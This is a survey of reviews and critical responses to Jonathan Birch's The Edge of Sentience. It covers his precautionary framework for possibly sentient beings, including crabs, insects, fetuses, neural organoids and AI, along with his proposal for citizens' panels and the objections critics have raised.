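# Critical reception of Jonathan Birch's The Edge of Sentience

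## What the book proposes and who reviewed it

*The Edge of Sentience* (2024), by Jonathan Birch, a professor at the London School of Economics (LSE), is a book of philosophy about how to make policy for beings that may be able to feel. His cases include people who do not respond after a brain injury, human fetuses, crabs, insects, AI systems and neural organoids, which are small models of the human brain grown from stem cells. LSE's *The Edge of Sentience now available online* (2024) announced that Oxford University Press had put the text online for free in July 2024 and that a print edition would follow on 15 August. Birch does not claim to know which of these beings feel anything, and he expects the uncertainty to last. He wants a way for a society to make decisions despite it.

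The book opens with the case of Kate Bainbridge, who at 26 contracted encephalomyelitis, an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord. For about five months she slept and woke but did not respond to anyone. Her clinicians gave her a tracheostomy and a feeding tube without explaining either to her, because they presumed she was unconscious. When she could communicate again, by keyboard, she reported that she had been conscious. The suction through her mouth had terrified her, she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain, and she had wondered why she did not eat.

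Birch draws an asymmetry from cases like this. Treating a sentient being as if it felt nothing (under-attribution) tends to do terrible harm, even when nobody intends any. Treating a being that feels nothing as if it were sentient (over-attribution) can waste money and attention, but he thinks those harms are often milder and easier to control. He concludes that policy should err on the side of caution. He recognizes that this advice gives almost no guidance by itself, since both a token gesture and a ruinously expensive ban could count as caution, so much of his framework is a method for choosing between precautions. Bainbridge's case is easy in that respect because explaining a feeding tube to a patient who may not hear takes almost no time or money, while most precautions for insects or AI will take more.

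### Sentience, candidates and priorities

Birch defines sentience as the capacity for valenced experience, meaning experience that feels good or bad to the one who has it. This is narrower than consciousness, since a creature whose experiences were all neutral would be conscious but not sentient. Sentience includes more than pain, and it requires neither intelligence nor a sense of self. Birch rejects a looser usage from 2022, when researchers in the journal *Neuron* applied the word "sentience" to a dish of neurons that had learned to play the video game Pong a little better. They meant only that the cells adapted to incoming signals, a definition that nearly every living cell would meet.

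Scientists disagree about what kind of brain sentience takes. Birch does not pick a winner. He proposes a scientific meta-consensus, an agreement among people with rival theories about which theories are realistic possibilities, and he puts five positions inside it, from the narrowest to the widest:

- Sentience needs mechanisms that only primates have, for instance in one part of the prefrontal cortex.
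- It needs the neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain, so only mammals have it.
- Mammals need the neocortex for it, but other animals can manage with structures that do a similar job, such as the pallium in birds.
- Mechanisms centred on the midbrain are enough, though only in vertebrates.
- Midbrain mechanisms are enough, and so are structures that do a similar job, such as the central complex in the brains of insects.

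Views outside this range include the ideas that sentience requires language and that all living tissue feels. Birch says these views lack the evidence to bear on grave practical decisions, though he does not claim that anyone has refuted them with certainty. For example, he argues against the language requirement by pointing out that people who temporarily lose language after a brain injury can often describe afterwards what they experienced. The meta-consensus is the scientific part of what he calls the zone of reasonable disagreement, the full range of scientific and ethical views that policymakers must take seriously.

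Birch calls a being a sentience candidate if the evidence meets two conditions. It must imply a realistic possibility of sentience that would be irresponsible to ignore in decisions affecting that being, and it must be rich enough for people to identify welfare risks and to design and assess precautions. Birch admits that "irresponsible" involves a value judgement. Sentience need not be more likely than not, but he argues that being unable to rule it out is not enough, because current science cannot rule it out for anything.

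Some beings fall short of being candidates only because too few people have studied them. Birch calls such a being an investigation priority if further research could plausibly make it a candidate and if human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions. He considered counting little-studied animals as candidates too, but decided against it because the label is meant to start a discussion of particular precautions, which would be guesswork without evidence. A species can therefore change status simply because researchers have run new experiments.

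### From principles to a decision

Three framework principles set out how people should act on these labels. The first is that people ought, at minimum, to avoid causing gratuitous suffering to sentient beings, whether intentionally, recklessly or negligently. Suffering is gratuitous when no reasonable ethical view could defend the activity that causes it, such as torturing an animal for fun. It is also gratuitous when the activity is defensible, as farming or medical research may be, but those doing it fail to take proportionate precautions. Birch keeps this principle minimal so that Kantians, utilitarians, Jains and Christians can all accept it for their own reasons, an aim he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls.

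Under the second principle, which covers beings whose sentience is in doubt, it is reckless or negligent to create risks of suffering for a sentience candidate without considering which precautions would be proportionate. This applies even to people who don't believe the animal feels pain. However, the principle doesn't guarantee the animal any protection. Birch imagines that dust mites might one day become candidates and that people might still conclude, after thinking about it, that no precaution is worthwhile. Under the third principle, judgements about proportionality should be made through informed, democratic and inclusive processes, and revisited when significant new evidence arrives.

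A precaution is proportionate when it matches the risk of suffering it addresses. Birch argues that a cost-benefit calculation cannot settle this, because people disagree about the values that would go into it. He instead offers four tests, called the PARC tests. A precaution must be permissible in principle, meaning compatible with the society's shared values. It must be adequate, meaning that it reduces the risk to an acceptable level or, if that is not possible, as far as any permissible option can. It must be reasonably necessary, meaning that it imposes no burdens beyond those adequacy requires. Birch's example is the European Union's 2018 ban on three pesticides credibly linked to the collapse of bee colonies; a ban on all synthetic pesticides seemed excessive for that threat. Finally, the precaution must be consistent with how the society handles comparable risks, though a panel may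 break with precedent if it can justify doing so.

Ideally, a citizens' panel of about 150 people, chosen by stratified random sampling, would apply the tests. In Birch's sketch, an open consultation first produces a shortlist of options. The panel then meets for six days, hears from experts and affected parties, and debates and votes on each test in turn. Experts answer the factual questions, such as how far an option would reduce the risk, and use a standard vocabulary, like the one climate scientists use, to state how confident they are. The citizens decide how much risk is acceptable, and the experts should keep their own opinions on that question to themselves.

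For a crab, the process would go roughly like this. Crabs have no neocortex, but two of the five scientific positions allow for other structures that do a similar job, so the answer depends on evidence about crabs themselves. According to *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026), a review essay by two philosophers, Birch gives particular weight to behaviour in which an animal seems to weigh one value against another. Hermit crabs under electric shock trade off the voltage against the quality of the shell they would have to abandon, which suggests to Birch that they represent what they stand to lose. On this and other evidence, he counts crabs as sentience candidates.

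A cook who doubts that crabs feel anything therefore has to learn why others think they might, and consider stunning the animal before boiling it. Birch thinks a ban on boiling crabs alive without stunning would be proportionate, but he offers this as a proposal for a panel to judge. The panel would ask whether the ban fits its members' shared values, whether stunning reduces the risk enough, whether the rule burdens kitchens and fishing businesses more than necessary, and whether it is consistent with the law on slaughtering vertebrates. Britain gave crabs legal recognition through a shorter process, in which the government accepted the advice of an expert team led by Birch and included them in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022.

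### How the book sorts its cases

Birch makes 26 proposals about particular cases, and the classifications below come from them and from the chapters behind them.

| Status | Cases |
|---|---|
| Sentience candidate | Human fetuses from the start of the second trimester; all adult vertebrates; octopuses, squid and cuttlefish; crabs, lobsters, crayfish and some shrimps; adult insects |
| Candidate on a condition | Neural organoids with a working brainstem, or an artificial equivalent, that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles; AI systems with the computational features that certain theories link to consciousness |
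| Investigation priority | Penaeid shrimps; insect larvae; spiders; snails and other gastropods; nematode worms |
| Neither | Plants; single-celled organisms; disconnected spinal cords; zygotes |

Birch's most direct proposals concern patients like Bainbridge. He argues that clinicians should assume that anyone with a prolonged disorder of consciousness may be able to feel, and should give pain relief at the signs that would prompt it in a conscious patient. He sometimes classifies closely related animals differently. Penaeid shrimps and crabs are both decapod crustaceans protected by the British Act, yet the book lists the shrimps only as an investigation priority. Adult insects qualify as sentience candidates, but their larvae do not because their central complex has not fully developed. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong quote Birch's concession that his reasoning about insects involves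 a judgement call on which "different expert panels could easily come to different views".

Birch bases his proposals on this sorting, but animals in the same category can be subject to different rules. Octopuses and adult insects are both sentience candidates, yet he would ban octopus farming and let insect farming continue under licence, with a code of good practice. He suggests a similar licence for companies whose work carries even a small risk of creating a sentient AI.

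### The reviews

The general reviews were warm. The bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman called the book "a masterclass in public-facing philosophy" in *Nature* in September 2024. Andrew Rowan repeated the phrase with approval in *"The Edge of Sentience" by Jonathan Birch* (2025), written for WellBeing International. In the online magazine *3 Quarks Daily*, Mike O'Brien found the book clear and useful for policy but doubted that democratic consultation is always the best way to represent animals. In the journal *Biosemiotics*, Claudio Rodríguez Higuera noted that Birch does not engage with biosemiotics, the study of signs and meaning in living things, and suggested that its account of communication and value in other organisms could complement his framework.

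Reviewers disagreed about how hard the book is to read. Gregory Tague's 2024 review, *The Edge of Sentience*, in the art and science journal *Leonardo*, credits Birch with making complex subjects readable but complains of a "long and jargon-filled discussion of consciousness". Marcin Urbaniak (2025), in *Spacer wzdłuż granicy doznania* ("A walk along the edge of sentience"), a review in a Polish journal of animal studies, thought Birch had avoided heavy jargon and recommended the book as compulsory reading for students in several fields. Urbaniak complained that some sections summarise too many intricate theories too quickly, that the abstract first half has too few examples of actual species, and that Birch never sketches how sentience might have evolved over hundreds of millions of years. The last complaint seems the most substantial, because so much of the case for invertebrate sentience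 rests on comparing brains that evolved separately for more than 500 million years.

In *Listening beyond the human*, a review for the animal studies journal *TRACE*, Mustafa Demir (2026) admired the book's balance of science and philosophy but questioned the line Birch draws between adult insects and larvae. Demir argued that larvae are future adults and deserve to live free from unnecessary harm. That is a fair moral consideration, but it does not answer Birch's reason for the line, which concerns what the evidence shows about larvae now. Demir also worried that panels of humans would favour humans and proposed reserving seats or speaking roles for people who represent other animals.

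Demir and Urbaniak both described sentience differently from Birch. Demir presented it as the capacity for subjective experience in general, leaving out Birch's requirement that some of that experience feel good or bad. By that description, a creature that experienced only static would count as sentient. Urbaniak described sentience as something more complex than bodily feelings such as hunger or pain, although pain is one of Birch's two standard examples. An animal capable only of simple pain might therefore not count.

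Reviews in specialist journals came later. Kristin Andrews, a philosopher who works on animal minds and had earlier written with Birch on what animals can teach about AI sentience, reviewed the book in *Philosophy of Science* in 2025. Carrie Figdor reviewed it in *The Quarterly Review of Biology* in 2026. The most searching response is an essay by Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong in the April 2026 issue of *Ethics*, which also covers books by Jeff Sebo and Webb Keane. They credit Birch with an impressive effect on British policy, but argue that his principles, taken at face value, could demote human interests much further than he intends.

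The largest body of comment is in the journal *Animal Sentience*, which published Birch's *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025) and invited discussion of it. By 1 December 2026 the précis had drawn 21 commentaries, from contributors including philosophers, neuroscientists, biologists and lawyers. Five have AI or artificial sentience in the title, a large share for a subject covered in three of the book's seventeen chapters. Several commentators combine praise with a reservation. The philosopher David DeGrazia called the book "a remarkable exploration" and supported its position, but offered a fuller defence of the view that sentience is what matters morally. Mark Briffa and Lynne Sneddon (2026), who study animal behaviour and welfare, found the case for continued research compelling despite unresolved conceptual problems. The legal scholar John Adenitire, in *Animal ethics and the lowest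 common denominator*, praised the book's clarity and rigour but feared that its search for consensus would leave animals with minimal protection.

Birch had not published a formal response to the commentaries in the journal by 1 December 2026. The précis predates the commentaries, so it is not a response to them.

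## Objections to the threshold for precaution

### How a being crosses the threshold

An animal usually becomes a sentience candidate when at least one theory that deserves weight in policy allows for feeling in a nervous system like the animal's, and researchers find the kind of brain structures or behaviour that theory predicts. Birch does not admit a theory just because nobody has refuted it. For example, he gives no weight to theories that place consciousness in the cerebellum, at the back of the human brain, because people born without one have trouble controlling their movements but can otherwise develop normally. He excludes these theories even though the cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons to the cortex's 16 billion, and would be the likeliest site of consciousness if the number of neurons decided the matter.

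To assess the evidence about particular animals, Birch relies partly on eight criteria from his team's 2021 review of octopuses, crabs and their relatives for the British government. Four concern the nervous system: the animal has receptors for harmful stimuli, it has brain regions that combine information from several senses, pathways connect the two, and painkillers or similar chemicals change how it responds to harm. The other four concern behaviour: the animal trades off harm against reward, it tends or guards an injured spot, it learns about harm in ways that go beyond simple conditioning, and it seeks out painkillers when injured. The team had high confidence that octopuses met at least seven of these. For penaeid shrimps, it had high confidence only that they had the receptors, mostly because few people had studied them.

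Appel and Elwood's hermit crab experiments, published in 2009, are relevant to the trade-off criterion. The shock acts on the crab directly but the value of the shell does not, so Birch thinks the crab has to represent that value to weigh it against the shock. On the neuroscientist Björn Merker's theory, a brain system that does this kind of central evaluation is enough for feeling.

Birch limits the argument by comparing the crab with a nematode worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has fewer than 400 neurons. The worm will cross a drying surface to reach an attractive smell only if it is hungry enough, which looks like the crab's trade-off. However, researchers have traced the worm's behavior to what is probably a single inhibitory connection, through which hunger weakens its detection of the threat. The worm doesn't have to represent any benefit or danger that it is not already sensing.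 The distinction is reasonable, but as Birch grants, scientists know much less about the crab's mechanism. The case for the crab therefore rests partly on nobody having found an equally simple explanation for its behavior.

For insects, Birch relies less on evidence of pain. Bumblebees will accept a hotter feeding pad if they expect sweeter sugar water there, and they choose before they reach the pad. Bees and fruit flies also vary in how willing they are to gamble on an ambiguous cue, and researchers often treat such shifts as a sign of mood in mammals. Fruit flies can learn to connect a sight with an event that follows after a gap, and a distraction during the gap disrupts the learning, which suggests that it involves attention and working memory. Birch thinks such evidence takes bees and fruit flies over the threshold, but nobody has run these tests on the vast majority of insect species.

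To cover insects other than bees and fruit flies, Birch turns to the central complex, which all adult insects have. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein have argued that it does for an insect roughly what the midbrain does for a vertebrate, building a model of the moving body in space. Birch already counts sharks and lampreys as candidates because they share midbrain mechanisms that scientists have linked to sentience in a few other species, and he thinks it would be a double standard to refuse insects the same inference. He recognizes that one could instead demote sharks and lampreys, along with every insect except bees and fruit flies, to investigation priorities. He calls this choice a judgement call, and it is a large one, since including all adult insects multiplies the number of candidate species by at least twenty.

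Birch classes insect larvae as investigation priorities rather than sentience candidates because their central complex has not finished developing. An immature central complex is visible in fruit fly larvae at the last stage before metamorphosis, but this reveals little about other species, which pass through anything from six stages (black soldier flies) to 24 (some mealworms). Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that a more popular class of theories ties consciousness to connections across a network and does not require any particular region. On those theories, an unfinished central complex is little evidence about whether larvae are sentient. That seems right, but the classification has less effect on insect farming than it suggests. Much of today's insect farming involves larvae, and Birch's proposed licence would apply to farms raising either group.

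### Midbrains and plants

Some scientists interpret existing evidence as support for feeling in plants and even bacteria. Birch calls these views speculative. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask why he does not also call midbrain theories speculative, and they find it unclear what standard midbrain theories meet that the others fail. SelfAwarePatterns makes the complaint more bluntly in the blog review *The edge of sentience in animals*, suspecting that Birch drew the line just where it lets him fight for the species he cares about.

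Birch's book gives two reasons for treating plants differently from invertebrates. The first is that scientists can test invertebrates with the same experiments they use to assess pain in mammals. For example, Robyn Crook injected pygmy octopuses with acetic acid. The octopuses scraped at the injection site, came to avoid the chamber where they had felt the acid, and came to prefer a chamber where they had received a local anaesthetic. In a mammal, this would clearly indicate pain. Birch invites plant researchers to produce comparable results. The second reason is that cephalopods, decapods and adult insects have brain mechanisms that work somewhat like the vertebrate midbrain, while plants have nothing similar. He grants that plants grow in remarkably flexible ways, but so do animal embryos, and biologists do not take that as a sign that embryos feel anything.

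He is harsher about single cells. In a 2021 review, Arthur Reber and František Baluška claimed that bacteria make decisions. Under that heading they cited only a magazine article in which the writer playfully suggested that *E. coli* has free will.

Together, these points make a good case that the evidence for sentience is far stronger in octopuses than in plants. They are a weaker answer to the question about midbrain theories, because Birch's second reason assumes that a midbrain, or something like it, is what to look for. The experiments probably provide most of the support for octopus sentience, and they do so without assuming this. The argument from them requires only that behaviour which indicates pain in a mammal is also some evidence of pain in other organisms.

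In a footnote, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest that Birch could adopt a survey-based standard, under which a species might be a sentience candidate if more than 20 percent of academics in relevant fields had more than 20 percent credence in its sentience. This would make the threshold easier to check. But someone would still have to decide which fields are relevant, and the result for plants might depend on how many botanists took part. A survey of credences would also leave out the half of Birch's definition that requires enough evidence to design precautions.

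In *Why is animal consciousness controversial?*, Birch (2025) appeals to expert opinion more loosely. He cites a declaration on animal consciousness that he helped organize, signed by 536 scientists and philosophers, as a sign that attitudes have changed. The declaration is some evidence of respectability, but it doesn't show how many experts would have declined to sign.

### Neutrality and the meta-consensus

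Critics disagree about whether Birch includes biopsychism, the view that all living things are conscious, in the zone of reasonable disagreement. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong say he does not, while Farhan Lakhany, a philosopher at San José State University, says he does. The book supports Lakhany's reading. Birch calls biopsychism "reasonable but highly speculative" and includes it, as a hypothesis, on his map of the zone. He excludes it only from the scientific meta-consensus, the narrower range of views that he thinks should affect decisions now.

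In *Walking the Tightrope* (2026), Lakhany argues that Birch faces a dilemma because he wants to guide action without taking sides on what consciousness is. If his standard is broad enough to respect biopsychism, every living thing becomes a candidate for sentience and the framework cannot guide action. If he requires scientific evidence, he can exclude plants and single cells, but biopsychists think that evidence is irrelevant, so requiring it is a theoretical commitment of the kind he hoped to avoid.

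Birch anticipated part of this. He argues that biopsychists can accept the meta-consensus if they admit that their view is speculative for now, and that they can keep hoping for better evidence. His best example is brain death. A brain-dead patient's heart may keep beating for a time, and much of the body is still living tissue, yet doctors may remove organs if the patient is a registered donor. Courts will not consider the argument that the tissue might feel something, and Birch thinks they are right. He takes the same view of the full version of integrated information theory, which explains consciousness by how strongly the parts of a system affect one another as a whole. He thinks people may offer it as speculation, but that it should not yet influence policy.

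The brain death example is persuasive because it shows how much we already rely on setting biopsychism aside, but it does not make the framework neutral. Someone who thinks life is sufficient for consciousness has no reason to regard a missing brain as evidence against consciousness. Birch comes close to conceding this when he describes his criteria as "theory-light" and says they are not completely free of theory. He could openly acknowledge, with little loss to his argument, that the framework is fairly neutral among the five positions inside the meta-consensus but takes a side against the views outside it.

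A more serious difficulty would arise if scientists did not agree even on which theories are realistic. Daniel West considers this case in *Navigating the edge of sentience without a scientific meta-consensus* (2026), and Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that Birch himself discusses reputable theorists who deny the supposed consensus. Birch offers the meta-consensus as a proposal, arguing that everyone should be able to recognize all five positions as realistic. He also points out that some of the stricter theorists already allow a good deal. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, for instance, at times seemed sympathetic to the primates-only position, but now says that the distinctively primate part of the prefrontal cortex is necessary only for the most demanding kinds of consciousness.

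A concession like LeDoux's falls short of agreeing that governments should take insect feelings seriously, so Birch has done more to show that such agreement is possible than that it exists. The framework could probably work without it, because the definition of a sentience candidate does not mention consensus. An expert panel could ask directly whether it would be irresponsible to ignore the possibility that crabs feel, but it would then find it harder to explain to the public why it had listened to some theorists and not to others.

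### Whether the evidence shows feeling

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that a hermit crab might represent the value of its shell without experiencing anything. A chess program weighs the loss of a bishop against control of the board, and people constantly adjust their balance while walking without being aware of most of the adjustments. The crab also might not represent anything at all, since a system can sometimes balance competing pressures just by moving from one physical state to the next. The SelfAwarePatterns reviewer raises a similar worry about trade-off experiments in general, suggesting that the smell of a reward might set off an impulse that simply overpowers the impulse to escape.

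In *Unconscious humans, autonomous machines and the difficulty of knowing*, Marian Dawkins argued that simple machines could easily meet all eight criteria, and that many complex human behaviours occur without sentience. She was criticising the 2021 framework, as Birch and his colleagues had restated it in a journal article, rather than the book. The difference matters because the framework had a fixed rule that an animal deserved protection if there was high confidence that it met at least five criteria. In the book, Birch treats the criteria as warning signs and leaves the number required to judgement. He also looks for different markers in AI.

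Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues give the fullest defence of the old rule in their 2025 paper, *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*. They admit that the criteria produce false positives. Unconscious humans meet all four of the neural criteria. Rats with the higher parts of the brain removed still show flexible self-protection, and cats with the same parts removed can do some basic associative learning. Fischer and colleagues reply that the rule was meant to identify when the evidence is strong enough for some precaution, not to prove sentience, and that accepting false positives means missing fewer animals that suffer.

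Fischer and colleagues support the five-of-eight threshold by comparing it with the United States' decision in 1970 to extend its Animal Welfare Act to birds. By their count, the research available in 1969 would have shown with high confidence that birds met three of the criteria, with weaker evidence for two more. Adult insects, taken as a class, now meet seven. They argue that if the decision about birds was commendable, it is hard to say that five is too low. They answer the objection that people in 1970 already had good reason to think birds were sentient, whatever the experiments showed, by arguing that behaviourism was still influential and that many people thought consciousness required a neocortex or language, neither of which birds have.

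This argument about consistency is helpful, but I would not put much weight on it as a defence of the criteria. The 1970 law left out birds used in research and agriculture, so it avoided many of the most expensive cases. The law shows that a government once acted on thin evidence when the costs were limited, but it cannot show that the criteria identify which animals can feel.

Birch answers sceptics about behavioural evidence in his 2025 piece, a conversation between three characters who stand for voices in his own thinking. The sceptic brings up blindsight, in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex respond to things they report not seeing. One such patient walked down a long corridor and steered around the obstacles. If unconscious vision can do that, the sceptic asks, why should complex behaviour in an animal be evidence of experience?

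The moderate character, whose position is closest to the middle course Birch says he seeks, replies with an inference to the best explanation. The moderate argues that a feeling of excitement explains why a dog chases a ball better than an unconscious double of excitement does. Scientists would have to invent this double for animals while denying it in themselves. The sceptic answers that science should appeal only to causes whose existence and power it has established independently. The moderate responds that first-person experience does establish this, as when people return to a museum because they enjoyed the last visit.

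The reply works better for dogs than for hermit crabs. A dog resembles a person in its brain and much of its behaviour, so it would be odd if only one of them felt anything. A hermit crab is less like a person, and simple unconscious mechanisms are a more plausible explanation for its behaviour than for a dog's. Its similarities to a person may still be enough to make sentience a realistic possibility, which is all that is required for it to be a sentience candidate.

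Several commentaries on the précis also concern how to infer feeling from neural and behavioural evidence. Briffa and Sneddon focus on how to define sentience and make the definition measurable. Björn Brembs contributed *What does sentience mean at the neural level?* (2026). He and colleagues had earlier found that even a single sea slug neuron can undergo a simple form of reward learning, and Birch concludes that such learning is not evidence of sentience. Catherine Macri and Martin Giurfa discuss bees and their relatives in *From insect cognition to sentience* (2026). Birch cites work by Giurfa and others in which honeybees remembered a colour at the entrance to a maze and used it to choose a branch. He accepts that working memory does not settle whether bees are sentient, because people can apparently hold cues in working memory that they never consciously saw. *Stepping toward the edge*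 (2026), by Rony Hirschhorn, Niccolò Negro and Liad Mudrik, is another commentary on this question.

### What erring on the side of caution means

People who agree on the evidence can still disagree about what caution requires. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong illustrate this with two numerical examples. In the first, giving up 1 unit removes a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000. The expected loss is 10, so the trade is worthwhile by ordinary expected-value reasoning and needs no special principle. In the second, giving up 10 units removes a 1 percent chance of losing 500. The expected loss is only 5, so the trade sacrifices 5 units of expected value for safety. Precaution in the strict sense sometimes recommends such a trade.

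Critics find it unclear whether Birch wants more precaution than an expected-value calculation would justify. The case of Kate Bainbridge does not settle this, because sedating her had so little downside that an expected-value calculation would also favor it. Birch's adequacy test hints that he wants more, since it requires reducing risk to an acceptable level rather than maximizing expected value. But the test does not specify how much expected value a society should give up for extra safety.

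In *The varieties of precaution* (2026), Tomasz Żuradzki, a philosopher at Jagiellonian University, asks Birch to distinguish between competing forms of risk aversion. In the second example above, an expected-value reasoner would sacrifice at most 5 units, someone who gave the 1 percent chance the weight of a 3 percent chance would sacrifice up to 15, and someone who cared only about avoiding the worst outcome would sacrifice almost 500. The last two are both cautious in the strict sense, but they would support very different rules for a fishery or an insect farm.

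Birch argues for caution mainly on the ground that over-attributing sentience is "often" a milder mistake than under-attributing it. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that this proves little, since over-attribution could also often be the worse mistake. Judging which error tends to do more harm requires knowing how frequent and how severe each is, and that depends on the disputed science. In their example, a runaway trolley will destroy either a colony of ten million ants or your neighbour, and it is not obvious which choice is the cautious one, even if ants are sentient.

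Birch thinks we can take insects seriously without treating each one like a person. In *How to Live Nonviolently in a Large Sentient World*, a reply to critics of a separate article, Birch (2026) defends the view that robust rights for individual insects are untenable. This makes his position less alarming, but it leaves open how to compare a very large number of small possible harms with a human interest.

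Żuradzki also wants a justification of the asymmetry that takes the domain into account. This seems the most useful of the requests. Giving pain relief to an unresponsive patient who turns out to feel nothing usually does little harm, but stopping research on a neural organoid that feels nothing could delay a treatment for people who certainly suffer. In an earlier paper on laboratory substitutes for the human brain, Żuradzki argued that regulation should consider the consequences of both wrongly attributing and wrongly denying sentience. Birch can accommodate much of this when he assesses particular precautions, but then the asymmetry is a rule of thumb whose strength varies from case to case.

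Another objection concerns liberty. John Stuart Mill held that society may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others, and he did not want speculative harms to count. Otherwise, Catholics could ban other forms of worship by claiming to be harmed by them. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong describe this as a precautionary principle too, one that guards against needless restrictions and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to impose them. Birch instead puts the burden on the person whose activity might hurt a sentience candidate. They see no reason why either kind of caution should always take priority.

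Meeting the threshold, however, places only a light burden on liberty, because Birch's second principle requires people only to consider precautions. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong read it as also requiring people to do this responsibly and act on their conclusions, since otherwise a fishing company could comply by thinking about the matter for a minute and changing nothing. Even on that reading, recognizing a sentience candidate does not commit anyone to a ban.

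Żuradzki also asks for a fuller explanation of why the framework gives different recommendations in different cases. For example, Birch says that the line for human fetuses should always follow the earliest scientifically credible estimate of when sentience begins. Late-stage insect larvae also have developing brains, but he keeps them below the threshold until there is more evidence. He can answer that scientists have produced a credible early estimate for fetuses and not for larvae. If so, part of the difference comes from which beings scientists have chosen to study. Claudia Passos-Ferreira examines the fetal case in *Birch on fetal sentience* (2026).

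*How inclusive is the brainstem rule?* (2026), by Charlotte Gauvry and Nurida Boddenberg, examines how Birch's rule applies to neural organoids. The rule, which is based on whether an organoid has a working brainstem, fits the midbrain theories well. But three of the five positions in his meta-consensus give the leading role to the cortex or to structures with similar functions, and the rule does not settle how to treat an organoid with elaborate cortical tissue and no brainstem.

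## Citizens' panels, proportionality and the effect on animal policy

Birch has experts judge whether an animal is a sentience candidate but leaves the question of what to do about it to a citizens' panel. How much protection an animal gets would therefore depend largely on what these panels decide.

### How a panel would decide

Birch wants panels of at least 150 members. This is a compromise, because a polling company usually needs 1,000 or more people for a representative sample, but people deliberate best in groups of about 10 to 25. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero, another advocate of such panels, first suggested 300 members and later 450. In Birch's design, the members hear the evidence together, split into small groups to question experts and argue, and then reunite to vote.

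A panel of 150 would split into six to fifteen smaller groups. If only two members have cared for an unresponsive patient, most of these groups will include neither of them. Birch therefore lets the panel begin by co-opting new members from sections of the population that a decision would affect unusually badly. It can also co-opt people, such as relatives of patients or advocates for animals, to speak for those who cannot take part.

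The PARC tests divide the remaining work between experts and citizens. Suppose the panel is considering Birch's proposed licence for insect farms. To test its adequacy, experts estimate how far a code of good practice would reduce the risk of suffering, and citizens decide whether they can accept the risk that remains. To test its reasonable necessity, experts compare the costs of different codes, and citizens ask whether they could justify those costs to the farmers. Birch thinks non-specialists have an advantage here, because a justification the farmers could not follow would not justify the costs to them. Elected representatives then adopt, amend or reject the panel's recommendation.

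### Why experts should not decide alone

Experts who advise on a risk often have to weigh very different harms against each other, using a weighting that nobody else has examined. Birch calls this the "tyranny of expert values". In his example, British epidemiologists advised closing schools in March 2020, which implied that a shortage of intensive care beds would be worse than the harm to children. Birch objects that a small group of scientists had to make this trade-off for everyone, using their own values. He does not claim that their advice was wrong.

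Birch thinks adding ethicists would not solve the problem. They can explain the main positions and propose consistent ways to resolve a conflict, but they have no special knowledge of how much weight each value deserves. He also rejects measuring every policy in well-being-adjusted life years, an idea popular with some of his LSE colleagues. This would impose one theory of what makes a life go well, and nobody knows how to extend the measure to animals. Birch sees no good reason to prefer any particular rule, such as counting a year of a dog's well-being the same as a year of a person's, or seven times as much.

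Birch has more respect for elections and referendums, but thinks they are poorly suited to these questions. Parties campaign mostly on taxes and spending, and have a strong incentive to favour voters over beings who cannot vote. A government could not realistically hold a new referendum whenever someone published an important experiment on shrimps.

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that people outside a panel have not heard its evidence and so have no reason to defer to the panel. In one of her examples, a panel becomes convinced that the law should require veganism, but most of the public does not. Birch replies that his panels would have a narrower task because they would start from the widely shared view that people should take proportionate steps against causing suffering. Legislators would keep the final say, and if a panel contradicted a government's core policy, a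 referendum might have to settle the matter. This is a good answer to the charge that panels are undemocratic, but it also means that panels would have the least power over practices that most people regard as part of their way of life, such as eating meat.

### Practical objections

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that 150 to 450 people could all speak and reply to one another in a reasonable time. Birch's small groups largely meet this objection, though members would still vote after hearing only part of the argument.

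The two critics also ask who would choose the options for the panel. If experts did, the process would stop being democratic before the panel met. Birch sees this danger in Climate Assembly UK, where experts drew up the shortlists and seem to have left out radical plans, such as the Green Party's carbon tax of £500 a tonne. Options can also be too vague to guide policy. About 99 percent of that assembly endorsed forests and better forest management, but this result did not help to choose between the Conservatives' plan for 30 million trees a year and Labour's for 100 million. Birch would publish the shortlist well in advance and let outside groups force the panel to consider other feasible options.

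That condition gives much power to whoever judges feasibility. Birch criticizes an expert report from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, for repeatedly calling intensive animal farming "entrenched" and treating this as a reason to edit animals' genes to suit the farms. He thinks the public is better placed than experts to judge what is truly entrenched. By the same reasoning, the public should have some say over what is feasible.

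Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also worry that most citizens would need long study to understand disputes about consciousness. Birch once had similar doubts, but changed his mind after answering questions at the Nuffield Council's public dialogues on genome editing in 2021 and 2022. The participants deferred to experts on the science but often disagreed with them about values. For example, they noticed that editing animals to resist disease could strengthen a trend towards intensive farming that ought to be reversed. This is encouraging, but it is one person's account, and it concerns farm animals whose capacity to suffer few people doubt. A panel on insects would also have to consider that the animals might feel nothing.

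The last practical objection is that the proposal would require too many panels. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think each policy and each kind of animal would need its own panel, which would have to meet again whenever significant evidence appeared. Each six-day meeting of 150 people would take 900 days of citizens' time. They admit that they have no attractive alternative, since they also dislike leaving the matter to politicians or scientists, holding a general vote, or doing nothing. Birch suggests less demanding versions for smaller organizations. A university could run its own panel, and the boards that review British animal research could use the PARC tests to give their lay members a clearer role. A chef without time for either could imagine defending the kitchen's rules to a panel, though Birch calls that a poor substitute.

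### Whether human panels would favour humans

Even if a panel ran smoothly, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong expect its human members to protect human interests and established customs. In *3 Quarks Daily*, Mike O'Brien expresses a similar but milder doubt about democratic consultation. Birch answers that panels may co-opt representatives for animals. He would not require this, because he wants the public to trust the results and thinks the decision to include other species must realistically come from humans.

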